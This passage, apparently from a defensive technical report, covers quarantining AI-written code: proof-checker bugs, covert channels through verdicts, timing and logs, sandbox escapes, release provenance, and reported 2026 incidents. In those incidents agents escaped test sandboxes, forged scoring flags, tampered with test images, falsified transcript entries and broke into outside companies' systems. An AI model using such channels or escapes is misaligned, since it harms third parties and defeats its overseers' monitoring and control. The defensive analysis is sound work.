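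The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not protect against this bug, because the meaningless parameter was part of the exported data. Comparator did protect against a different kernel bug from a few days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only with hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. An inert export stops such code from interfering with the kernel, but doesn't help if the kernel checks the data incorrectly.

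More kernel faults were found in August, some of them with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes which other checkers would have caught each one.

| Fault in Lean's kernel | Protection from other checkers |
|---|---|
| The answer to "are these two expressions equal?" could depend on earlier questions | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
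| A test for whether something is a proposition could give the wrong answer | nanoda accepted the false proof, while lean4lean probably did not have the fault |
| A counter could overflow on a machine with plenty of memory and corrupt the kernel's data | nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime software |
| Old versions of an arithmetic library could give wrong results in rare cases | Kernels that don't use the library would catch the errors |

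As with panels of language-model judges, extra checkers help most when their errors are independent. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developer copied that part of the official kernel's design, so running it alongside the official kernel would not have caught the bug. nanoda's different language and runtime protected it from the memory fault, but not from a mistake in the logic it shared with Lean.

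The memory fault also casts some doubt on Comparator's choice to run Lean's kernel inside its own process. The reason for that choice is that the worst result would be a false acceptance, which could happen in a separate process too. But memory corruption can sometimes let data take control of the program that reads it. A separate sandbox for the kernel would limit that damage.

Mathematicians have found similar bugs in other proof systems, including Isabelle (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). So far, there is little sign that AI systems exploit such bugs unprompted. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

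### A checker with its own proof

After the July bug, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36. They also began to simplify Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner considered neither measure a complete solution and wanted a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

Mario Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean. Carneiro had proved parts of that checker correct and found one soundness bug in the process, but the proof was unfinished. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build a quicker alternative. It was a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Every Lean expression *e* would have a meaning [*e*], which was a set. Whenever the checker simplified *e* to *e′*, it would also have to prove that

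[e] = [e′]

and whenever it decided that *e* had type *t*, it would have to prove that

[e] ∈ [t]

This guarantees each individual proof but provides little assurance about the checker as a whole. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

con-leche, which Breitner finished shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, carries one general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. The extra cost at each step therefore disappears, which helps to explain how it could check 1.5 million declarations in about three minutes. con-ron offers the same guarantee in Rust. Because the guarantee covers Lean's logic as well as the checker's code, it also answers the worry that the logic itself might contain a contradiction.

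The guarantee depends on set theory being consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The guarantee prevents con-leche from accepting a false theorem, but not from making the safer error of rejecting a true one, as the older version did. The compiler and processor used to run con-leche remain in the trusted computing base, but its agreement with nanoda on a different machine makes an error there less likely.

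### Whether it is the right theorem

A correct checker establishes that the statement in the Challenge is true, and people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. The statement is therefore false, because the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero and *n* is 3. This mistake is fairly harmless because no valid proof of the statement can exist, and someone would eventually ask why. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally covered only values of *a*, *b* and *c* below 100, a model could prove it easily and every checker would accept the proof.

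The name of a theorem is no guide either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Alpöge's theorem avoids this problem because it uses Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, the definition is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

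Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Its known, "trivial" zeros are the negative even numbers, and it has no ordinary value at 1. The statement is short enough to compare with a textbook, but a reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland also tested the meaning by using the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly wrong definition would probably have made some of those derivations fail.

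Many results have no vetted statement of this kind. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in its statement, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He regards the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is good evidence against a random mistake in defining one of the groups, which would probably make the classification false and impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

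Sometimes the theorem formalised in Lean isn't the one advertised. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

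Comparator can't close this gap when the Challenge leaves a definition for the producer to fill in. Suppose a Challenge asks a model to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying a statement *A* and proving that the hypothesis is true if and only if *A* is true. The Challenge's author expects *A* to be "true" or "false". The model could instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself as *A*, and Comparator would accept a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation calls definitions left open in this way "definition holes" and requires a further verifier, possibly a person, to examine whatever fills them.

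Mathlib has no definition of a correct invoice. If the firm wanted a proof that the patch calculates tax correctly, it would have to write the formal statement itself, and it might forget the rule for rounding each line to the nearest penny. A patch that rounded wrongly could then have a valid proof. The firm could look for such omissions by trying to derive the totals of past invoices from its statement. It could also ask another agent to prove the statement for a program that it knows to be faulty, since a successful proof would show that the statement is too weak.

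## What may leave the quarantine, and in what form?

The firm learns nothing from testing the invoicing patch until a result leaves the quarantine, and it can't use the patch until the patch leaves too. Everything that leaves is untrusted data, including logs, error messages, screenshots and the patch itself. Even the verdict, which the host itself computes, depends on what the patch returned.

### The confinement problem

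Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson considered a leak harder to notice than bad work because it usually leaves no sign, while bad work produces incorrect outputs.

In one of Lampson's examples, a program can leak a customer's data through its bill. The program has to report to its owner how much the customer owes, and that amount can encode something about the data. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more effort.

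Lampson sorted the routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the program writes to and someone else reads later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out but can carry more than they should. Covert channels were not meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary its load on the computer, and a second program can read a message from the changes in speed.

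The verdict on the invoicing patch can leak information just as the bill can. Suppose the tests use real invoices, and the agent hears after each attempt whether its patch passed. A patch could return a wrong total whenever a particular customer owed money. The agent would learn of the debt from the "fail" verdict, but the firm would see only an ordinary failed test.

Lampson's simplest rule, that a confined program may not call any other program, would prevent most useful work. A more practical rule lets the customer decide everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, but enforcing it can be demanding. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit how much each channel can carry. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) made this a procedure for US government systems. Designers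 identify the covert channels, work out each one's maximum data rate, and eliminate, slow or monitor them.

### How much a verdict can carry

If a verdict has *k* possible values, one run can carry at most

log₂ k bits

Over *n* runs there are kⁿ possible sequences of verdicts, so together they carry at most

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the bound for a single run in two steps. A program can't leak more information than its output contains, and the output can't contain more than the logarithm of the number of values it might take.

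The actual leak is often much smaller. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check, which has two outcomes and so reveals at most one bit. It reveals a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the password is a random 64-bit string, one guess reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the outcome is almost certain to be "no".

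The bound holds however cleverly someone has written the patch, so the firm can limit the length of a hidden message without recognising it. A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, whereas a single 10,000-byte log can carry 80,000 bits.

| Output of one run | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| One of 16 fixed result codes | 4 bits |
| Running time, to the millisecond, up to 10 minutes | About 19 bits |
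| Log of 10,000 bytes | 80,000 bits |
| Uncompressed colour screenshot, 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | About 50 million bits |

The running time belongs in the table because *k* has to include every difference the recipient can observe. The patch can finish at any of 600,000 milliseconds, so an agent that sees when the verdict arrives could learn far more from the delay than from the verdict. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov describes this as sending information by when something happens rather than what happens. Memory and disk use can carry data in the same way if the agent can see them. The firm can close the timing channel by always reporting the verdict ten minutes after the start, but then every check takes as long as the slowest one it allows.

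Even a small number of bits can matter, since 256 one-bit verdicts could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The firm should therefore limit the number of attempts as well as the size of each answer, and keep keys out of the sandbox. The bound also does not make verdicts more reliable, since a false acceptance needs only one bit.

### Logs and error messages

Cutting the output to one bit makes failures hard to understand. If the patch fails, the developer needs to know whether it miscalculated the tax, ran out of time or couldn't find a library. Without an explanation, the firm might reject a good patch because the test machine was broken. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), a system for recording how people make software, uses a program's messages, error output and return value as evidence of whether each step worked.

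Fixed result codes are a reasonable compromise. The host could report "wrong total", "timeout", "failed to build" or one of a dozen other codes, and keep the full log in the quarantine. A developer who needs more detail can read the log there, in a viewer with no network connection. If the tests use invented invoices, the firm can release more of the log.

The reader also needs to know where each line came from. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's system for running agents in virtual machines, labels each observation in its record as trusted or untrusted. The host's settings are trusted, while anything derived from what the virtual machine sent is untrusted. The exported record contains only a keyed fingerprint and the size of each observation, so it can show that the observation is unchanged while keeping its content unpublished.

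Like the agent's README, a log can also contain special sequences that act on the terminal displaying it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that a contestant at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin this year broke into OpenAI's Codex through a single flaw of this class, a failure to neutralise special sequences in its input. The firm should clean the log as it cleans the README, and cut it to a fixed length before it leaves quarantine.

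Neither step removes ordinary sentences, which matters if the reader is a language model. A developer may well paste the log into a coding agent and ask for a fix. If a customer's name field contains a planted instruction and the program prints that field in an error message, the instruction reaches the agent. Screenshots carry the same risk, since many models can read text in pictures. An agent that reads logs or screenshots from the quarantine should therefore have no more permissions than the one that wrote the patch.

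### Files that trusted programs act on later

An agent can affect the host without breaking out of the sandbox itself. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, Pillar Security, 2026) describes ways around the restrictions on the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on.

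Many files in a software project control what other programs run. Some list the tasks an editor starts when someone opens the folder, and others name the helpers a version-control program calls. The sandbox let the agent write these files because they were inside the project. The editor then read them outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions. Developers had assumed that an agent confined to the project folder couldn't affect the rest of the machine.

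Pillar lists five of its seven findings as fixed. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but downgraded them because it considered them hard to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handover, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the manufacturers' fixes support its account.

NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent from writing to any of its tools' configuration files, even inside the project. The tool shouldn't offer the user a button to approve such a change, so anyone who wants it has to make it by hand. Tracekit Box is less strict and accepts changes to sensitive files if the operator explicitly consents. Explicit consent seems adequate for a release, where someone is reviewing one finished patch. The invoicing patch has no reason to change such files, so the firm can refuse any such change.

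Fail-safe defaults apply here too, so the firm should list the files that a patch may change rather than the files it may not. One bypass that Pillar found got past a rule that recognised a settings folder by its usual name, because the folder could have another name. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were open to a bypass, depending on the kind. A list of forbidden files has the same weakness.

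### Checking one version and using another

Suppose the patch passes its tests at 10:00, and at 10:05 a release program copies it from a folder that the agent can still write to. A process left over from the agent's session, or a colleague, could have changed a file in between. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a system checks something and later acts as if the result still held.

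Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this fault in AI agents. In 56 of the 66 everyday tasks they examined, such as banking and scheduling, an agent following the correct steps would read something and later rely on it being unchanged. One of their defences combines the reading and the later use in a single tool. In tasks using the messaging program Slack, this cut the average gap between the two from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which leaves an attacker much less time, but still some. With all three defences in place, the share of runs containing the fault fell only from 12% to 8%.

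The firm can do better, because a finished patch doesn't need to change while the firm examines it. The firm already tests its own hashed copy, so it only has to release that copy. The release program must install the same bytes it hashed. If it hashes a file in a shared folder and then reopens the file to install it, the file could change between the two steps.

The destination can change as well. If a colleague edits the tax table during the tests, the released program will combine the patch with a table nobody has tested it with. Tracekit Box checks the destination for changes just before it writes anything.

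### Releasing the patch

1. **Admit only listed files.** The release program takes changed source files of the expected types from the expected folders. It refuses shortcuts, settings files and anything else. Documents leave only as the rebuilt or flattened copies that the firm has checked.
2. **Read the patch strictly.** The program rejects anything malformed or ambiguous. Tracekit Box also has Git, the standard version-control program, read the patch in an empty folder, and stops if the two readings differ. Otherwise, the firm might approve one change and Git might apply another.
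3. **Match the verdict.** The program compares the patch's hash with the hash beside the passing verdict. If they differ, the patch goes back for testing.
4. **Rebuild from source.** The firm compiles the program on a clean machine that has never run the agent's code. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes, the result should match the program that passed. If it isn't, the firm has to run the tests again on the new build.
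5. **Sign the record.** A separate service signs the verdict, using a key that the build and the tests can't reach.
6. **Install.** The release program confirms that the destination hasn't changed, then writes the approved files itself.

The clean machine in step 4 still needs a build sandbox. Rebuilding doesn't work for a trained model because, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, nobody can reproduce a model's training bit for bit. A hash can show that the firm is releasing the model it tested, but not that the agent trained the model the way it described.

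For step 5, the firm could use the format in SLSA's *Verification summary*. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users. The summary contains the artefact's hash, the verifier's identity, the time, the policy and the result ("passed" or "failed"). The format also recommends including a hash of the exact policy, which here would cover the tests and the rule for passing. The record therefore links *a*, *c* and *v* in v = V(c, a).

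Whoever installs the program has to decide which signatures to accept. SLSA requires them to accept only particular combinations of signer and verifier, so a valid signature from the agent's developer would not be enough. Where the signing key is kept also matters. In Ghosh's paper, the signer of the records ran under the same user account as the rest of the host software. The agent couldn't reach the key from its virtual machine, but any other program under that account could have forged a record.

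### What provenance proves

Provenance is a record of where an artefact came from and how it was made. With in-toto, the project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, who may perform it and which files should pass from one step to the next. Everyone who performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. Before installing the product, the user's software compares these records with the plan.

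In-toto catches a skipped test, a step performed by the wrong party, or a file that someone changed between steps. Torres-Arias and colleagues give the example of Linux Mint, where attackers redirected people to a modified disk image even though every package in it was signed. In-toto assumes that the attacker doesn't have the owner's key. It also doesn't set standards for the steps themselves, as CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment* makes clear, so a plan with a useless test can produce a perfect set of records.

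SLSA addresses the related question of whether the program people run is the one that someone examined. It doesn't cover code quality or producers that deliberately make malicious software. In the invoicing case, the firm has decided not to trust the producer. Provenance can therefore show that the released program came from the tested patch, but the firm has to rely on the tests to judge the patch itself.

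Two attacks this year show how an accurate record can accompany a malicious program. In May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a web-programming project, all with valid provenance records. According to SLSA (2026), a stranger's proposed change ran inside the project's pipeline and planted files in a store that the project's release process later reused. The planted code then took the credential that identified the pipeline and used it to publish the packages. The records correctly named the project and its pipeline, even though hostile code had been running there.

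The records met SLSA's second level for builds, which doesn't require isolation. The third level requires that one build can't plant files for another or reach the signing key, and according to SLSA, a platform that met it would have blocked this attack. The pipeline runs that published the packages also failed, because a test step caught a problem after publication. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. The firm's service avoids publishing from failed runs by signing nothing until every test has passed.

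In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to add code to several projects without review. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 malicious packages, again with valid provenance. Isolated builds would not have helped, because the malicious code was already in the source. A rule to accept only reviewed source code might have stopped the attack, and SLSA's latest version includes a way to record such reviews.

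Independent rebuilding can catch problems that a signature can't. If another organisation builds the same source on its own machines, files planted in the first pipeline won't reach its copy, and if the build is reproducible, comparing the two outputs will reveal the difference. Rebuilding would have reproduced the June attack, though, because both builds would have started from the same bad source.

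### Permissions after a pass

A pass shows that the patch worked on the firm's tests, and some bad patches pass. In the earlier invented example, even with tests that nobody could rewrite, about one passing patch in 21 was unsound. If passing gave a patch full access to the firm's systems, the unsound patch would get it too.

The firm should instead give the released program only what its job requires. The permissions it had during testing are a good starting point, and each addition needs a reason.

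| Permission | During the tests | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Invented samples, read-only | This month's invoices, read-only |
| Results | One short message to the host | Draft totals in a separate table |
| Network | None | The exchange-rate service, through a proxy |
| Credentials | None | None in the program; a broker outside holds a read-only key |
| Duration | 10 minutes | Until the monthly run ends |

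The last row deals with what Rashidi calls lingering authority, where a permission outlasts its task. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives agents temporary permissions and withdraws them as soon as each subtask ends. The firm can likewise withdraw permissions when its monthly run ends, so that a hidden fault can't touch the invoices for the rest of the month.

NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents can be applied to requests that the table doesn't cover. Some files stay off limits even if a user approves access. A short list of exceptions covers known needs, and the system refuses everything else unless a person approves the specific request. Each approval should apply only once. For the invoicing program, the customer database could be off limits, while an accountant could approve a single request to read an old invoice.

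These limits don't stop the program from writing a wrong total in the drafts table. For the first few months, the firm can run the old program alongside it and compare the results. If the patch was supposed to correct the tax on books, any change to an invoice without books needs an explanation, and an accountant checks the other changes before anyone sends a bill. After that, the firm can relax the comparison, but only for this version. The agent's next patch will have a different hash and will start again with the test permissions.

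## How does isolation fail in practice?

A sandbox protects the firm only if someone has closed the connections that should be closed, the services left open can be used only for their intended purpose, the isolating software and the processor have no exploitable flaw, and somebody responds to alarms. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real companies' systems from test environments because some of these conditions were not met.

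Those agents were more dangerous than an invoicing patch because the companies were measuring the agents' hacking ability with the usual safeguards turned off. But the firm's sandbox relies on the same assumptions.

### A connection that nobody had closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret text (the flag). According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

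Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth, from January, in August.

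| Model | How it interpreted the situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Tested the connection and concluded that it was a replica of the internet | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
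| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Similar reruns suggested that the internal model's decision to stop may have been luck.

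The models could therefore attack whatever the network settings let them reach, regardless of the prompt. Telling them "you have no internet access" did not block any connections, and it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 made a related mistake when it assumed a real company was a permitted target partly because it could reach the company.

The firm could make the same mistake by trusting a settings file that lists the patch's network access as "none". The sandbox may not match that setting, so the firm probes the network before it admits the patch. Anthropic said that carefully validating every internet path was one measure that could have exposed its problem sooner.

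In an incident that AISI reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using internet access that AISI had deliberately given it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This incident differed from the others in that no boundary failed.

Agents can also find configuration mistakes themselves. In March, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported tests in which leading models escaped badly configured containers when asked to.

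### A permitted service that became a way out

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, their containers could reach Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network so that agents could install software. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to fetch packages.

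This made Artifactory a deputy in Hardy's sense, with a power that the agents lacked. OpenAI had blocked the agents from connecting directly to outside addresses, but previously unknown flaws in Artifactory let them send requests through it.

The permission to install packages also let separate sandboxes communicate through Artifactory, which became what Lampson calls a storage channel. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory password, and other agents found such notes and replied. When OpenAI later rebuilt the service, agents wrote messages in folder names. Leaving these messages didn't require a software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

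METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used passwords that users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy private code.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to forge the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version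 made no such check, so the forged flags would have passed without the attack.

Agents also tried to tamper with the test itself by changing *c*, the verifier commands. They made Artifactory store their own machine image under the name of a trusted test image, so that a later test could have used a target they had prepared. OpenAI found no evidence that any test used the substitute. A verifier that requests an image by its hash, as the firm's protocol requires, would reject one with different contents.

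#### The dates

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | No response reported |
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
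| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Investigated an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, removed the shared password from new workloads, blocked known flaws and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet through another flaw | No response reported |
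| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No response reported |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert on 19 July, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

Other accounts give different dates. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) places the first probing around April, but the earliest event in OpenAI's report is the failed attempt on 8 May. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives Hugging Face's own dates, which start with an action on 9 July. Those dates cover the whole campaign of about four and a half days, including activity on other companies' machines. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, from 11 to 13 July, which agrees with OpenAI's account.

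OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists the rebuilt Artifactory under 8 July, but according to the technical report, testing resumed on 7 July. The 7 July date for testing is probably right, since METR also gives it as the start of the new runs.

METR looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the rest of the table relies on OpenAI's own account. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens called the companies' early explanations plausible but pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify them.

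#### The repairs

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and required a small virtual machine for every workload there. It is also adding two separate sets of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Any service that high-risk workloads can still reach is being restricted or replaced.

These changes did not immediately close every route. The agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups did so in September, and according to Green, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model as a result. Name lookup is so basic that people may not think of it as a connection, so the firm should list every service its sandbox can contact, including those that come with the operating system.

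### Alarms that did not stop the run

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. A team saw the message board in late May, an alert on 27 June led responders to the right evaluation, and Artifactory's failure in July revealed that somebody had taken administrator control of it. Each time, the tests continued or soon resumed.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The alarms may also have been easier to dismiss because the test was a hacking exercise, in which suspicious traffic is normal. After the responders repaired the flaw they knew about, the agents found another.

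OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, although the estimate was made in hindsight. The earlier alerts had also come in time, but there was no rule about who had to stop the tests, and when. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies fail-safe defaults to people, because uncertainty now leads to a pause.

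The firm can write a similar rule into its verifier commands. The patch doesn't need to connect to anything, so the commands can automatically end the check at the first attempt to open a connection, and a person can investigate afterwards.

An intruder whose keys still work can get back in after the run is stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator control. A firm that suspects a breach should replace every key the sandbox could have reached and rebuild the affected machines.

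The firm should also treat the agents' own records with caution. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where an agent had replaced the command it appeared to run with another. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had altered the logs available to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true, since a log may correctly record a command that the sandbox then replaces. The firm should therefore base its alarms on activity observed from the host.

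### Flaws in the isolating software

On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape one of OpenAI's containers and take over the host machine. No model had managed a kernel-level escape in the March tests. Installing a patch can prevent this kind of escape, but Green notes that the flaw was already weeks old and that OpenAI had not patched it when it rebuilt Artifactory.

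Virtual machines have flaws too. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites an August test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of one. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain such a capable agent because it contains too much attackable software. Even a virtual display adds to the risk. This supports the use of stripped-down virtual machine monitors like Firecracker. Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running untrusted code, also had a flaw in October 2026.

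Sometimes the isolation is sound and the flaw is in the software that handles messages across it. Willison describes a flaw that Parameter Labs found in ChatGPT, which displays AI-written web pages in an isolated frame. The frame could send messages to the surrounding page, and a software library there inserted their contents without checking who had sent them. A malicious page could use this to read another user's private data. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. The firm's own system is likely to be weakest in a similar place, the small program that collects the patch's answers, because far fewer people have tested it than have tested Linux or Firecracker.

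A patch has fewer chances to escape than a live agent, which can look around, try something and adapt. The patch runs once, and its code has to be written before it reaches the test machine. But the agent that wrote it may have learned a lot about the firm's systems while working, so the firm should use different machine images for the agent's work and the test.

### Leaks through the processor

A program can also obtain secrets across a boundary even when all the software is correct. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, exploits a technique processors use to save time.

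A processor may have to wait for the outcome of a check, such as whether an invoice number is within a table. Instead of waiting, it predicts the outcome and carries on, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded steps may have read data from memory, leaving a copy in the cache, a small store that is much faster to read than main memory. Another program can sometimes time its own memory reads to work out what the discarded steps fetched, and from that infer data it has no permission to see.

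Sharing hardware matters because these traces are mostly useful to programs on the same processor. Two virtual machines have separate kernels and memory, but they may still share a cache or take turns on the same core. Updates to processors and operating systems limit the guessing or clear its traces when the processor switches between programs, usually with some loss of speed, but researchers have kept finding new variants. Reserving whole cores for one job reduces the sharing, and using a separate computer removes it.

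A leak could affect the firm's verdict as well as its secrets. The harness keeps the correct invoice totals on the host so that the patch can't copy them. If the patch could infer £880 from the host's memory, it could return that number and pass without calculating anything. This attack would be difficult on an up-to-date machine, and the firm can easily prevent it by loading the correct totals only after the patch has returned its answers and stopped.

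### Why two layers can fail together

Since any of these protections can fail, OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent ones. The value of a second layer depends heavily on the word "independent". The probability that both layers fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose two layers, A and B, each fail with probability *p*. If the failures are independent, A's failure doesn't change the chance that B fails, so both fail with probability *p*². If whatever defeats A always defeats B, both fail with probability *p*, and the second layer adds no protection.

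Most real systems are somewhere in between. Let *c* here stand for the probability of a shared cause that defeats every layer at once, and let *q* be the probability that a layer fails on its own when no shared cause is present. A single layer then fails with probability

p = c + (1 − c)q

and *n* layers all fail with probability

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time and one fifth of those failures come from a shared cause, so *c* is 0.2%.

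| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.20% |

The shared cause makes two layers fail together about 20 times as often as they would if they failed independently. A third layer barely helps because it leaves that cause in place, so the firm would gain more by finding and removing the cause.

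The 2026 incidents contain several examples:

- **A password.** OpenAI gave many workloads the same Artifactory password, and agents used it first to exchange notes and later to obtain administrator control.
- **A supplier.** One company built all four of the tests in which Claude reached the internet, so running more of its tests gave no independent check on the isolation.
- **An argument.** Anthropic later tried new monitors on the Mythos 5 record. They missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them, too, that the environment was simulated.
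- **An assumption.** Both companies turned off safeguards to measure what their models could do, and relied on the sandbox to make that safe. When the sandbox failed, the other layers were already gone.

Layers of defence can also interfere with each other. Willison reports an attack against Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. In a few trials, Claude detected that it had started a malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but the classifier blocked that command.

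The number of attempts matters as well. If the chance of getting through is *P* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

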